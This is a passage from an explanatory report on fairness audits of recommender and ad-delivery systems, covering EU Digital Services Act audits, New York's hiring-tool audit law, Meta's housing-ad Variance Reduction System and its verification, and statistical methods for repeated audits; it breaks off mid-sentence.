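BDO nevertheless gave X an overall opinion of "Negative", entirely because of the ten untested requirements. Without them, the opinion would have been "Positive with comments". BDO found no breaches, but a reader who counted only overall opinions might conclude that it had been tough on X.

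BDO's conclusions on Articles 27 and 38 were all positive. BDO questioned staff, read X's terms and documentation, and confirmed that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. The published audit steps do not include measuring how a user's choice changed the feed or comparing groups of users. BDO had a legal right to ask for the live ranking weights, which X's published code leaves out. The report, which X partly redacted, does not show whether BDO asked for them.

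The previous auditor reached negative conclusions on X's risk assessment, but BDO reached none. Because BDO belonged to the group, it was predictable that it would not judge the disputed duties. The change of auditor does not prove that X was seeking a milder verdict, since companies change auditors for many reasons and EU rules for other kinds of audit sometimes require it.

### The 2026 round and the TikTok finding

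By 1 December 2026, platforms had published some but not all of that year's reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) follows four topics through the filings of 12 services: the EU's guidelines on protecting children, age checks, generative AI, and scams. Unequal treatment by recommenders is not among them, which suggests where companies and their critics are directing their attention, though the reports may still cover it.

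The auditor FTI rated its client Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, rejecting the company's reasons for not checking every visitor's age. Pornhub had kept FTI after the first negative result, so companies do not always replace a critical auditor.

The Commission has meanwhile begun to judge risk assessments itself. On 6 November 2026 it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* its provisional finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risk that its feed draws people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. The finding concerns harmful content, not fairness between groups. TikTok can contest it, but if the Commission confirms the breach, it could fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

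Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 report. TikTok acknowledged the danger of repetition but gave it a combined rating with several other risks, such as dangerous challenges: medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. Readers therefore could not tell how serious TikTok considered the feed's contribution. An assessment of discrimination could just as easily have the same faults.

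To support the lower rating, TikTok cited the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. However, its main safeguard spreads out similar videos that do not break any rules, so the number of removals does not measure whether that safeguard works. Likewise, a job site could not show that it treats women fairly by counting the sexist posts it has deleted.

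Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that the Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data rather than relying on the company's account. They also analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, and kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them. One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm, which fits what Goyal and colleagues found on much simpler systems.

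KPMG had a right to inspect TikTok's systems but gave no conclusion on Articles 34 and 35 in 2024. Article 34 covers every kind of risk, so an auditor who skips it because the Commission is investigating addictive design also leaves the company's work on discrimination unassessed.

### New York's audit of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower than the DSA, but it does require a fairness calculation. Since July 2023, employers may use software to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

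The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, so the results can reveal, for example, a gap that affects only Black women. The law does not set a minimum ratio that a tool must meet.

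The median can be a poor cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 510 men and 490 women score above it. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the top 100 candidates and 70 of them are men, the ratio that matters to applicants is 0.43, and the required audit does not show it.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the hiring decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with an embarrassing audit result therefore has a reason to decide that the law does not apply.

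The city did little to check whether companies complied with the law. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller reported that the department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential breaches among the same companies.

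A good fairness law would require a specific calculation, as New York's does, and cover a fixed list of companies, as the EU's does. New York's law lets employers avoid the audit, whereas the EU can see whether the companies on its list publish their reports. However, the EU leaves auditors to decide what to measure.

### What happens when the company pays

An auditor has a reason to avoid upsetting a company that can replace it the next year. Even without conscious bias, the auditor might accept the company's definition of a vague term, ask for a document instead of running a test, or write "positive with comments" where a stricter colleague would write "negative". The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, but it does not stop the company from hiring a different auditor the next time.

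The DSA audits alone cannot show how much more lenient auditors are when the client chooses them. X replaced its critical auditor, while Pornhub kept a critical one. X received the only negative conclusions on risk assessment in 2024, but this may be because it complied less well than other platforms. To tell whether a favourable audit reflects a lenient auditor or a compliant client, someone would have to change how auditors are chosen and then check their work.

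*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

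The experiment is strong evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits and that a better one can influence companies. But it changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Its findings apply best to audits that produce a number someone else can check, as a technician can remeasure smoke from a chimney. A gap in exposure is such a number, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a platform assessed discrimination "diligently".

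### Accreditation, assignment, standards and oversight

Before the DSA became law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a campaign group, proposed separating auditing from consulting, avoiding long ties between auditors and clients, and giving the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services a stronger role in setting standards. The final law limits consulting work and caps an auditor's tenure at ten years. That is a long time for a recommender that may change every week, and a firm can still hope to keep the client for the full ten years.

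Accreditation would require auditors to prove their competence before taking on such work. Costanza-Chock and colleagues favour formal evaluation of auditors, possibly leading to accreditation, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) also supports accreditation. Accreditation could keep out firms that know accounting but not recommenders. It would do little about auditors' dependence on the companies that pay them, since EY, KPMG and Deloitte could easily hire the experts they needed and would keep the same clients. Expensive requirements might also shut out the university groups that have developed many of the best tests.

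Common standards would make it harder for auditors to pass a company on paperwork alone. Chapman wants minimum requirements for data and evidence, and shared definitions of the DSA's vague terms. Holznagel is less concerned about auditors interpreting the law differently and sees some disagreement as useful while the law's meaning is unsettled. The rules can accommodate both views by setting minimum tests and requiring auditors to defend their own judgement of the results.

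Solarova and colleagues would add tests with simulated users. One example compares simulated teenagers aged 14 to 17 with simulated adults aged 18 to 25 who have the same interests. Each simulated user spends up to an hour a day on a platform for 20 days, and the researchers record the adverts it is shown. If the teenagers do not get significantly fewer personalised adverts than the adults, the researchers would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

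That last step is a mistake. A platform that had greatly reduced personalisation for teenagers might fail the audit only because the auditor used too few accounts to detect the difference. Auditors could use the same design, with a threshold set in advance and a margin of error, to compare the job adverts shown to otherwise identical men and women. A standard that did not cover such details would spread errors like that last step to every platform.

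An oversight body would inspect the auditors. *Outsider Oversight* models this body on the board the United States created to supervise company auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. For recommenders, it could read the confidential working papers, repeat a sample of the tests and bar firms that do poor work. It would be particularly useful for the parts of an audit that the public cannot see. But it would need its own engineers and access to data and, as New York shows, a duty achieves little when the responsible office does not look for breaches.

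Having a regulator assign the auditor addresses the conflict of interest most directly. The company would still pay, but into a common fund, much as the largest platforms already pay the Commission a yearly fee for supervision. The auditor's next job would then depend on the regulator's opinion of its work. A government that disliked a platform could choose a hostile firm, but drawing at random from an accredited list would reduce that risk. The US settlement over Meta's housing adverts uses a different arrangement, in which the consultancy Guidehouse reviews Meta's figures and a court supervises compliance.

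Assigning auditors to platforms has the best evidence behind it, but in the EU it would probably require new legislation, because the present system is based on platforms hiring their own auditors. The Commission can amend its own audit rules sooner. It should stop auditors from leaving out platforms' duties that are under investigation, and require at least one measured comparison between groups wherever a recommender affects access to work or housing. For job adverts, the auditor could report how often equally qualified women and men saw the same vacancies, with a margin of error. The Commission's own investigators could then repeat the measurement on a few platforms each year, without telling platforms which ones they had chosen.

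## A worked case: the repeated audits of Meta's housing adverts

The audits of Meta's housing adverts are the fullest public example of a repeated fairness audit. A US court settlement required Meta to measure every four months how far the audiences of these adverts departed from an agreed baseline. A hired firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures. Meta met its targets in every published report, but outside researchers later tested the system it had built to meet them and found that it could reduce the number of people who saw the adverts.

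### The settlement

In August 2018 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint accusing Facebook, now Meta, of breaking the Fair Housing Act. The complaint covered both the targeting options Facebook offered advertisers and how its software delivered their adverts.

Facebook changed the targeting first. In March 2019 it settled a separate lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and agreed to remove targeting options that described protected groups. It also modified a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites an outside audit that still found demographic bias in the modified tool.

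In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement on the same day. The department described the case as its first to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay a penalty of $115,054, the highest the law allowed, Reuters (2022) reported. The other terms mattered far more to a company of Meta's size. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing adverts and to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that makes the audience that sees an advert more closely resemble the audience eligible to see it.

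The settlement did not yet specify how close. The two sides had until mid-December to agree on targets, and Meta briefed the department every month on the system's performance in the meantime. Without an agreement, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of the year. They agreed in January 2023, which extended court oversight to 27 June 2026. Because the parties chose the targets knowing what Meta's software could do, Meta was likely to be able to meet them, but the targets may reflect what was feasible more than how much skew home-seekers should have to accept.

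### The formulas

An advert's eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any advert on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each showing of an advert is an impression. For each group g, Meta compares two ratios:

eligible ratio = impressions of all adverts shown to eligible users in g in the past 30 days ÷ impressions of all adverts shown to all eligible users in that time

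delivery ratio = this advert's impressions shown to g ÷ all of this advert's impressions

The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible ratios are 50 percent each for men and women, but men receive 40 percent of the advert's impressions and women receive 60 percent. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10 percent. To match the baseline, Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men.

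Meta calculates variance separately for sex, which it takes from users' profiles, and for race or ethnicity, which it infers from surnames and addresses. The racial groups are Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Finally, coverage counts how many adverts stay within a limit:

coverage = housing adverts with variance at or below the limit ÷ all housing adverts counted

The baseline gives more weight to people who see many adverts. If 1,000 eligible men each saw 200 adverts last month and 1,000 eligible women each saw 300, the eligible ratio is 40 percent for men and 60 percent for women. An advert delivered in that split has zero variance, although the eligible audience is half men and half women. Meta has more opportunities to show an advert to heavy users, but last month's impressions also depended on its own delivery software, so past skews can enter the baseline. Ebadolahi (2025),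 in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that the goal should not depend on past delivery.

The baseline also depends on the advertiser's targeting. If a landlord advertises in an area where 90 percent of eligible impressions go to white users, an audience that is 90 percent white counts as perfectly fair. VRS corrects only disparities that arise after the advertiser has chosen whom to target.

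### How VRS changes an audience

Whenever Meta has space to show someone an advert, it holds an automatic auction among the adverts aimed at that person. The advert with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. Most advertisers set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bids.

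VRS multiplies the bid to make an advert more or less likely to win the auction. Suppose a housing advert has reached too few men, and the next person who could see it is a man. With a bid of 2, an action rate of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.02, its total value is 0.12, and it loses to a rival advert with a total value of 0.13. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.14 and the housing advert wins.

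VRS measures the advert's audience repeatedly while the campaign runs. A machine learning model receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the potential viewer, then raises or lowers the bid. The model does not receive the viewer's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as if it had used them directly.

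### Targets and results

The targets apply to housing adverts with at least 300 impressions, and stricter targets apply to those with more than 1,000. The first results below come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024), and the others come from its June and October reports.

| Adverts and variance limit | Target coverage | Sept–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
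|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 or more impressions: sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| 300 or more: sex, 5% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| 300 or more: race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| 300 or more: race, 5% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| Over 1,000 impressions: sex, 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Over 1,000: sex, 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Over 1,000: race, 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
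| Over 1,000: race, 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta passed every test, and coverage for race improved, but in late 2023 it met the first race target by only 1.2 percentage points. The targets also allow almost a fifth of adverts to exceed the 10 percent limit for race by any amount, so Meta could still pass if one of those adverts went entirely to white users.

After each four-month period, Meta calculated its coverage and sent a report to Guidehouse and the Justice Department. Guidehouse then either verified the result or explained why it could not. For May to August 2024, Meta reported on 30 September and Guidehouse on 30 October. If Meta had missed a target, it would have had to explain the likely cause and how it would fix the problem. After two misses in a row, the parties could start a dispute procedure that might end in court.

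Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, but the department had to consent. If the department had refused, it could have proposed its own candidate, and if the two sides still disagreed, the court would have chosen. Meta therefore had less control over the choice than platforms have over their DSA auditors.

### What Guidehouse could and could not check

For each advert, Meta gave Guidehouse the eligible and actual impressions, broken down by group, along with its own variance figure. Guidehouse recalculated coverage from these totals. All 24 results in the table matched Meta's to the first decimal place.

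The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is little evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse had no data on individual users from the real campaigns. Imana and colleagues add that it ran no test adverts and received no information about costs. If Meta had assigned impressions to the wrong groups, both calculations would have contained the same mistake. The settlement let Guidehouse request more information only if it needed the information to verify the agreed targets, and the court would make the final decision in any dispute.

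Guidehouse partly compensated for this by testing Meta's method on invented users and adverts. While following up the results, Meta discovered a fault in its own system that recalculating the totals alone would not have exposed. To estimate an advert's eligible audience, Meta takes a sample of up to 6,000 users. Its software was meant to raise an alert if more than 1 percent of samples returned fewer than three-quarters of the users requested. Between 24 November and 31 December 2023, about 10 percent of samples fell below that level. Meta introduced a replacement on 16 January 2024.

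In its June 2024 report, Guidehouse noted another problem. Meta had left some housing adverts out of the calculation because advertisers had also labelled them with another category, such as jobs or credit. Meta still passed when Guidehouse included these adverts.

Guidehouse accepted samples of 385 users as large enough because they give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, but that margin is as large as the stricter variance limit. A sample of 6,000 users would reduce it to about 1.3 points. Random error in the baseline tends to increase measured variance, so it does not necessarily make Meta's results look better, but it can make individual adverts appear to meet the limit when they don't, or to miss it when they do.

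Mistaken racial labels are more likely to make the measured variance too small than too large. Guidehouse found that coverage depended on the probability Meta required before assigning someone to a group, and it accepted Meta's threshold of 50 percent as common practice. But with two groups and random mistakes in 20 percent of the labels, a true variance of 16.7 percent would be measured as 10 percent and pass. Recalculating the totals could not reveal this error because Guidehouse used the same labels as Meta.

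### An independent test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's cooperation. They adapted the paired-advert method by running the same advert with VRS on and off. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing adverts, so the researchers could not run a real one without VRS. Instead, they ran adverts for other things and declared one copy of each as housing, which turned VRS on.

The researchers used six adverts: one for a hair product, one for golf, two for universities, one for insurance and one for financial products. Each pair of copies tested either sex or race, and every test was repeated on three audiences, which made 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 pairs. Each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Every advert had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The two copies in a pair went to separate audiences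 so that they would not bid against each other, but they might therefore face different competition from other advertisers.

For race, the variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs without VRS and below 10 percent in all 18 with it. VRS brought the variance below 5 percent in 15 of them. For example, 60 to 65 percent of the hair-product advert's impressions went to Black users without VRS, compared with 43 to 44 percent when the researchers declared it as a housing advert.

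VRS had less to correct for sex, because the variance was already below 5 percent without it in 15 of the 18 pairs. That is 83 percent of the adverts, close to the 84.5 percent that the settlement required for adverts with more than 1,000 impressions. These few test adverts do not represent Meta's housing adverts, but they show that coverage can be high even when VRS has little effect. A compliance report would be more informative if it also gave the coverage for a random set of adverts with VRS switched off.

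The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the VRS adverts, which was 42 percent Black and 55 percent female. The audiences of the VRS adverts tend to fall close to their own average. The test is therefore weaker evidence that VRS makes audiences match the eligible audience than that it makes the audiences of different adverts more alike.

### Job and credit adverts

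Meta extended VRS to job and credit adverts in the United States in 2023, although the settlement covered only housing. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert. Between 55 and 60 percent of the impressions went to Black users, much closer to the result without VRS than to the housing result. The variance stayed above 10 percent.

This test used one advert and three audiences, so it cannot show how VRS performs on job and credit adverts in general, but the contrast with housing was consistent. Meta had promised a court to meet targets only for housing adverts. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta also publish its targets for job and credit adverts, because a company can extend the same system to new adverts while requiring much less of it.

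### Fewer people and higher costs

VRS also reduced reach, the number of different people who saw an advert. Across the 36 pairs, average reach fell by 9.82 percent, so a budget that had reached 1,000 people would reach about 902. The cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent on average, probably in large part because VRS raises bids for people the advert would otherwise miss and lowers them for people it would have reached cheaply. Advertisers pay the extra cost, but Meta does not tell them how VRS has changed their bids or costs.

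The settlement's targets could not reveal the loss because they are based on shares of impressions. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Each sex receives 100 impressions, so the variance for sex is zero against an equal baseline, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen the advert. They recommend calculating variance from the number of people reached in each group.

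A focus on shares also permits levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Suppose an advert reaches 600 women and 400 men, once each. If VRS changes this to 420 women and 380 men, the variance against an equal baseline falls from 10 to 2.5 percent, but the advert reaches fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues found that both groups' exposure fell in four of the six pairs for the hair-product advert. In a fifth pair, one group lost substantial exposure and the other did not gain a comparable amount.

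How much this matters depends on the advert. If a landlord has one flat to let, somebody will rent it, and each man who sees the advert has a better chance if fewer women apply. Levelling down can then redistribute the opportunity even when fewer people hear about it. But the settlement's definition of housing adverts also includes mortgages and home insurance, which a company can sell to many customers. Someone who misses such an advert loses the chance to compare that offer with others, and nobody else gains from that.

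The researchers also tested an alternative to VRS, dividing the $20 budget equally among four campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people than VRS in each group they measured, at a lower cost, so fairer delivery can cost less than it does under VRS. Housing advertisers could not easily split their budgets this way, because they often don't know users' race and the settlement barred Meta from letting them target by protected characteristics. Meta could divide the budget internally using its inferred labels, but that would mean treating users differently by estimated race, which VRS avoids doing directly.

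### Adverts that can escape the limit

Coverage counts every advert equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could in principle meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving the largest 19 percent of adverts uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the effect from 32,867 political adverts that ran in the United States in 2024, because Meta publishes spending and audience data for such adverts. The largest 19 percent had about 1.03 billion impressions, or 78.9 percent of the total, compared with about 250 million for a random 19 percent. For the 5 percent variance limit, Meta could leave the largest 39 percent of adverts uncorrected, and these had 90.3 percent of the impressions.

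These figures show what the targets permit, but there is no evidence that Meta exempted its biggest customers. Housing campaigns may also vary less in size than political ones. In every row of the Guidehouse results, adverts with more than 1,000 impressions had higher coverage than the full set, whereas exempting everything above that size should have lowered their coverage. But adverts with a million impressions could still do badly without changing the percentage much.

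Guidehouse had the impressions for each advert, so it could have checked whether the failures were concentrated among those with the most. Imana and colleagues recommend that the reviewer make this check and that the targets apply separately to small and large campaigns.

Ebadolahi criticises VRS for ignoring other characteristics, such as disability, and combinations of sex and race. Suppose each of the researchers' four groups makes up 25 percent of the baseline, and an advert is shown half to white women and half to Black men. Its variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black women saw it.

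### Meta's position

Meta did not dispute that delivery could differ between groups even when advertisers target fairly. When it announced VRS, Meta (2023) said people's interests and activity could affect how adverts spread across demographic groups. Its policies already barred advertisers from discriminating, and it presented VRS as an additional safeguard.

Meta's technical paper, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that variance fell significantly in simulations and live tests. The independent experiment supports that claim for housing. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, stresses that VRS measures groups only in aggregate and adds noise to protect individuals. Austin also acknowledges that the industry had not settled on one approach to fairness,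 but argues that Meta could not wait for consensus.

That is a reasonable defence of launching an imperfect system, but it is less convincing as a reason to keep a design that is worse for users and advertisers than an alternative researchers have now tested.

### After court oversight was due to end

Meta's duties under the four-year settlement to run VRS, report its coverage and pay a reviewer were due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension, and there is no public confirmation of whether VRS is still running.

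The published reports had stopped much earlier. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five Guidehouse reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. Five more four-month periods ended before the settlement was due to expire. Guidehouse may have reported on them privately, since the settlement required it to send its compliance reports only to Meta and the department. In December 2023 Austin promised that Meta would post the reports "on an ongoing basis", but by July 2026 Meta had not updated the page containing that promise.

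Home-seekers can sue, but a new federal government case looks unlikely for now because the government has given disparate-impact claims low priority. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says the Justice Department and the housing department refused to share discrimination data with NFHA, for the first time since its annual reports began in 1996. NFHA is a critic of the administration, which has tried to cut funding for local fair housing groups. The settlement permanently released Meta from related claims that the government already had when the settlement took effect in June 2022. But the government's promise not to file new lawsuits over the same allegations lasted only as long as the settlement, so a later administration could sue over more recent conduct if the skew returned.

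They would first need evidence, which an outsider could collect cheaply. Imana and colleagues budgeted $1,440 for advertising across all 36 of their pairs. If a new test found that declaring an advert as housing no longer changed its audience, that would probably mean Meta had switched VRS off or weakened it.

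## Repeating the audit and repairing what it finds

Someone would have to keep testing Meta's housing adverts because a fairness result describes a system only at the time it is measured. Engineers retrain the models, new items and users arrive, and the feedback loop between rankings and clicks keeps changing the data. Even changing one weight can have a large effect. Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016 and began counting each one five times as much as a like. According to Meßmer and Degeling, critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it.

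An audit's result can also change when nobody touches the code. Suppose recruiters on a job site view female engineers 80 times for every 100 views of male engineers, but view male and female nurses 100 times each. If a tenth of each sex are engineers and the rest are nurses, women average 98 views and men 100. If the site then attracts more engineers, so that they make up half of each sex, women average 90 views and men still average 100.

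### When to repeat an audit

A company can repeat an audit at fixed intervals, after certain events or continuously. A fault that starts on a random day goes unmeasured for an average of six months if audits are yearly, or two months if they happen every four months, as Meta's do. Audits on fixed dates also catch changes that nobody at the company noticed.

The European Commission's audit rules require each audited period to start no later than the end of the previous one, so no month can go unaudited. A platform may still pass despite a short failure. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), its auditor, EY, required the company's controls to work for at least 95 percent of the audited period, which allows about 18 days of failure in a full year. Under that threshold, a job site that ranked women lower for two weeks could pass unless the auditor considered the fault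 serious for another reason.

Some events should prompt a new audit even if none is scheduled. A new ranking goal changes what the system rewards, a new market brings groups that the last audit did not cover, and a new model may use proxies for sex or ethnicity that the old one did not. The DSA requires a yearly audit and also a risk assessment before some new functions launch, as the European Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* explains.

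Small changes can add up without setting off such a trigger. If a company audits only updates that widen a gap by 2 percentage points, ten updates that each widen it by half a point will add 5 points to the gap without prompting an audit. The company should therefore compare each version with the last one it fully audited, not just with the previous version.

Constant monitoring finds faults fastest, but it covers only the groups and outcomes that somebody has already chosen. A large company could monitor a few metrics weekly, test major changes before launch, and once a year review which groups and outcomes the audit covers and ask the people affected what it has missed.

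### The false-alarm problem

Suppose a company checks 20 independent metrics every week at the 5 percent significance level, and its system treats everyone alike. The company should expect 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week on average, with at least one in 64 percent of weeks. Engineers who investigate about 50 false alarms a year may start to ignore real ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each metric now raises an alarm only at the 0.25 percent level, so the company gets one false alarm about every 20 weeks. The stricter level also makes real gaps harder to detect, so the test needs 1.9 times as many people to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a given gap.

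The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts more false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms. It uses p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if the system treated the groups alike. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit:

limit for the kth smallest p-value = k × 0.05 ÷ 20

The auditor then finds the largest p-value within its limit, and flags that metric and all those with smaller p-values. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and the others are above 0.05. The first four limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the procedure flags three metrics. Bonferroni would flag only one. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team deciding what to investigate, while Bonferroni is safer for an auditor about to accuse a company in public.

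A company can also wait to act until the same metric triggers an alarm two weeks in a row. If the weeks are independent, this reduces false alarms to 20 × 0.05² = 0.05 a week, the same rate as with the Bonferroni correction, but it delays every response by a week.

Weekly tests can miss a small gap that never goes away. If chance makes a weekly figure vary with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a steady gap of 3 points will be statistically significant in only about one week in five. A cumulative sum chart, which factories use to spot machines drifting out of adjustment, adds up the evidence:

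this week's total = last week's total + this week's gap − 1.5, or 0 if that is negative

If the alarm sounds when the total passes 10, a steady gap of 3 points will set it off after about seven weeks. Random ups and downs will mostly cancel out.

Even a trivial gap can be statistically significant on a large service, so an alarm should go off only if the gap also exceeds the tolerance in the written scope.

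### Finding the stage at fault

Engineers can start by recording each group's share at every stage. On a job site where 40 percent of qualified candidates are women, women might make up 39 percent of the candidates the software retrieves, 28 percent of the 100 with the highest scores and 27 percent of the final list. In that case, engineers would examine the scoring model first.

After finding a problem, an auditor can switch off one part of the recommender at a time to see whether the problem disappears, but Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *FunnelAudit* how this test can fail. They rebuilt a recommender from a published design in which nine retrieval routes each propose up to 200 items. In one version, the software merges the proposals into 200 candidates, and a ranking model picks ten to display.

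For one real user in a set of film ratings, the ranking model put *Mary Poppins* in 15th place, too low to appear. One route had not proposed the film, and switching off that route alone made no difference. Switching off three other routes instead still left the film out. When the researchers switched off all four, the film rose to sixth place, because the first route had been helping competing films reach the final 200.

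FunnelAudit starts with a written contract that specifies the disputed result, the parts the auditor may change, the owner of each part and the later stages that must run again after a change. The software tries every combination of parts switched on and off, which makes 512 combinations for nine routes. For each part, it looks for the smallest set of other changes that leaves the result as it was but makes that part decisive:

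responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + number of other changes needed)

The route in the *Mary Poppins* example scores a quarter. A part that changes the result by itself scores 1.

Li and colleagues examined 258,809 cases from film, beauty and retail data, each involving an item that the user later chose. When they switched off one part of the recommender at a time, they found at most 7.45 percent of the links between a result and a part responsible for it. About 90 to 98 percent of the items missing from the recommendations stayed missing whatever the researchers switched off. The ranking model may have kept many of these items out, but the researchers did not test it.

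The method is more useful for tracing responsibility than for choosing a repair, because it can identify a route that matters only after engineers disable three others, and such a route is a poor place for a fix. It also explains only why a single item did or did not appear. To learn why one group gets less exposure than another, auditors would have to run it on many items from each group and compare the results. Even if engineers don't use the full method, they should rerun every later stage when they test a change, because the other parts of the system will respond to it.

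### Choosing a repair

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, distinguish changes to the data, to the training and to the finished results. A company can also change the rules of the product, as Twitter did when it began to show photos in full. For the job site, the options might look like this:

| What changes | Example | Main drawback |
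|---|---|---|
| Data | Replace recruiters' clicks with ratings from assessors who do not know the candidate's sex | Slow and expensive |
| Training goal | Penalise the model for scoring equally qualified women lower | Engineers may have to redo the work for each new model |
| Final ordering | Reorder the list so that women appear in proportion | The software needs to know each candidate's group, and the scores stay biased |
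| Product rules | Stop filtering out people with career breaks | Does not correct the scoring model |

Repairing the stage at fault is usually better than reordering the final list, because it removes the cause. Geyik and colleagues at LinkedIn nevertheless chose reordering because one component could serve many models. It could also run after other rules had changed the list, such as a rule that removes candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. They also found it hard to remove bias from data or training, because other information can reveal a person's sex and the models keep changing. They regarded reordering as a "fail-safe" that could work alongside repairs to earlier stages.

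### LinkedIn's candidate search

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for candidates among LinkedIn's members. For each search, the software calculates the share of each sex among all members who meet the recruiter's criteria, and it is designed to keep that share throughout the ranking. If p is a group's share, the first k places should contain at least p × k of its members, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up.

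The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group still below its maximum.

In the earlier job-site example, four of the eight candidates are from group A and four are from group B. The new list puts A's best candidate first. The top two places must include at least one person from B, so B's best candidate comes second, and the groups then alternate to the end of the list. This raises the ratio of B's exposure to A's from 0.57 to 0.78 and makes the list 1.3 percent less relevant to recruiters. The ratio is still just below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule, because A comes first in every pair of places.

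LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. Half of them, chosen at random, received reordered results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1 percent, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the method for all Recruiter users.

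The rise to 95 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the test measured the same rule that the software enforces. A search also counted as unrepresentative if a group fell one person short at any point in the list, so the original 33 percent may exaggerate the problem. A better guide is the paper's measure of skew:

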